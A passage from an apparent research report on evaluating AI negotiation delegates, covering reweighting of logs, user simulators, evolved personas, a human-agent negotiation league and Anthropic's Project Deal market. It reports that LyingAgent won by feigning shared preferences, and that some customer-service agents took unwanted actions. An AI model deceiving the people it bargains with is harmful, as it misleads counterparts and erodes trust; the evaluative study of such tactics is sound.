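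Reweighting can't help with moves the old delegate never made. If it never opened below $8,400, the logs contain no evidence of how sellers would react to an opening offer of $8,000. The estimate can also be biased if the old delegate was a person who could hear a seller hesitate on the phone, because the log leaves out part of what guided the offers.

The method therefore suits small changes to a delegate that chooses from a short list of moves with known probabilities. For larger changes, the evaluator can use the logs to build a simulated seller and run the new delegate against it. Lobel and Parr describe this way of estimating a policy from old data, but it brings back the simulator error that reweighting avoids.

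### Do improvements in simulation help with people?

Researchers can test whether an improvement carries over to real users by training copies of the same agent with different simulators and then letting people use them. Two studies from 2026 did this, although neither involved bargaining.

One is the writing experiment described earlier, in which Suh and colleagues found that training an assistant with a model of real users helped people, but training it with a role-playing language model did not. They also tried to improve the role-player, and tested the resulting assistants on 1,024 real conversations between users and chatbots. Other language models judged the results. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained one. Starting from real opening messages and adding personas raised this to 61.3%, still below the 68.4% achieved with the model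 trained on real messages.

Using a larger, more capable model as the role-player brought no clear gain. But when Suh and colleagues increased the size of the model trained on real messages from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate rose from 68.4% to 75.0%. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that switching to a stronger language model makes a simulated seller a better practice partner.

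The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on the user. It probably matters a great deal in bargaining too, because the result depends on the other side at every turn.

#### Evolved personas

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) keeps the role-playing model but searches for better personas. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas for each task. These might include a distracted commuter or a forgetful elderly person. Each program's score depends on how human a classifier rates its conversations and how well its personas cover the range of real users' behaviour. The search builds on the highest-scoring programs. The resulting personas contain concrete instructions, such as to give only one requested detail at a time.

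Annotators judged these simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. The researchers then trained one customer-service agent on conversations with the standard simulator and another on a mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first agent completed 29.5% of tasks and the second 36.4%.

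The paper describes this as a 23% improvement, a relative increase that amounts to only 7 percentage points. If each agent had about half the chats, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −5 to +19 points, and it should be even wider because each person took part in several chats. The second agent also had about twice the odds of success when the researchers compared the agents within each task, and it took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the first.

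The evolved personas probably helped, but the evidence is not strong. The participants also weren't behaving entirely naturally, because a language model suggested directions and ways to behave during the chats.

#### Practice in bargaining

The closest evidence from bargaining concerns people who practised against a program. Lin, Gal and colleagues (2012), in *Training with Automated Agents Improves People's Behavior in Negotiation and Coordination Tasks*, had some people negotiate with KBAgent and then with QOAgent, while a control group met only QOAgent. Practice against KBAgent raised average scores against QOAgent in three of the four roles, by 37 points for employers, 113 for job candidates and 275 for those who played Zimbabwe. Those who played Britain did 34 points worse, which could be chance. But QOAgent is also a program, and many of the same researchers had built both programs,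 so the experiment doesn't show whether the practice would have helped against people.

A direct way to test a delegate would be to train two versions with different simulated sellers and have both bargain with people. With a standard deviation of 0.30, detecting a difference of 0.10 in average surplus share would take about 141 negotiations per version. This would be expensive but feasible, since the customer-service and writing studies each recruited dozens or hundreds of people.

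### Contests with people and a market for real goods

In 2017, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition added a league in which programs bargain with people. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) describes five entries and a baseline program called Pinocchio. Each entry faced 25 people recruited online. Each person had one ten-minute negotiation with one program over how to divide four kinds of items, and those who bargained well had a better chance of winning a $10 prize.

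LyingAgent earned the most points, beating Pinocchio by an average of 9.6. It pretended to want the same items as the other person, so it could appear generous when giving up items it hardly valued. Agent Cena, which used tough statements and displays of negative emotion, beat Pinocchio by 6.9 points. The difference between LyingAgent's and Cena's scores could be due to chance. People liked Pinocchio best, and the conciliatory Wotan came second. A principal who will deal with the same people again might therefore prefer a program that earns fewer points but is better liked.

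LyingAgent's tactic works only if the other side believes the lie. A scripted counterpart that ignores words would not react to it, and a language model might believe it more readily than a person would, so scores against either could be misleading about how well the program does with people. To help check a simulator, an evaluator could run the league's six programs against simulated counterparts and see whether they finish in the same order as in the league. But with only 25 people per program, scores between 0 and 1, and a standard deviation of 0.30, each league average would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.12, so only large gaps between programs would be informative.

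Project Deal, a market that Anthropic ran for its employees, comes closer to a field trial. AI agents bargained over belongings that people wanted to sell, and made deals without asking the people they represented for approval. Anthropic honoured the deals in only one of the four parallel markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Every agent in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so the evidence that Opus got better prices than Haiku comes from markets whose deals were never carried out. This probably had little effect on the prices, because AI agents did all the bargaining in every market.

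The exchange of goods also exposed a kind of mistake that a price can't show, when one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the principal already owned. A simulation that scores the agent against a fixed utility function would miss this mistake unless the function included what the principal already had.

A bargaining style that earns more in simulated role-plays may not do so in a market for second-hand goods. In Project Deal, some employees told their agents to negotiate aggressively, but this had no clear effect on whether items sold, or on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those employees had set. In the MIT-led contest between language models, by contrast, dominant agents got better terms in the deals they made. The contest used much larger samples and more elaborate instructions, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

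Because AI agents represented both sides, Project Deal can't show how a delegate would do against a human seller. The AI-run vending business mentioned earlier had human customers, but running a shop involves much more than bargaining, so its worse results with people don't show how well the agents negotiated.
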